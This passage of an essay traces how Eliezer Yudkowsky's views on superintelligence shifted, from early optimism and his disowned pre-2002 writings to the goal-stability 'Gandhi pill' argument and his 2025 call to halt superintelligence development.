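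Yudkowsky later came to agree with Bostrom. On his website, he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that can modify itself will likewise tend to keep its original goals, so the future may depend on the goals of the first mind able to improve itself. This is nearly the opposite of his advice in 1998. In a paper listed on the site, he treats AI as both a potential catastrophe and a potential solution to other dangers. By 2025 he was much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

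On the same page, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That covers most of his contributions to the early debate, including the doubling calculation, Algernon's Law, the design for a seed AI and "The Plan to Singularity". He still presents the intelligence explosion there as the central issue, but he gave up his confidence that it would turn out well and the designs he had hoped to start it with.

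Wishful thinking explains his later view poorly, since he came to fear the event he had once printed on T-shirts. Critics can still reply that his view remained apocalyptic, with doom in place of salvation.
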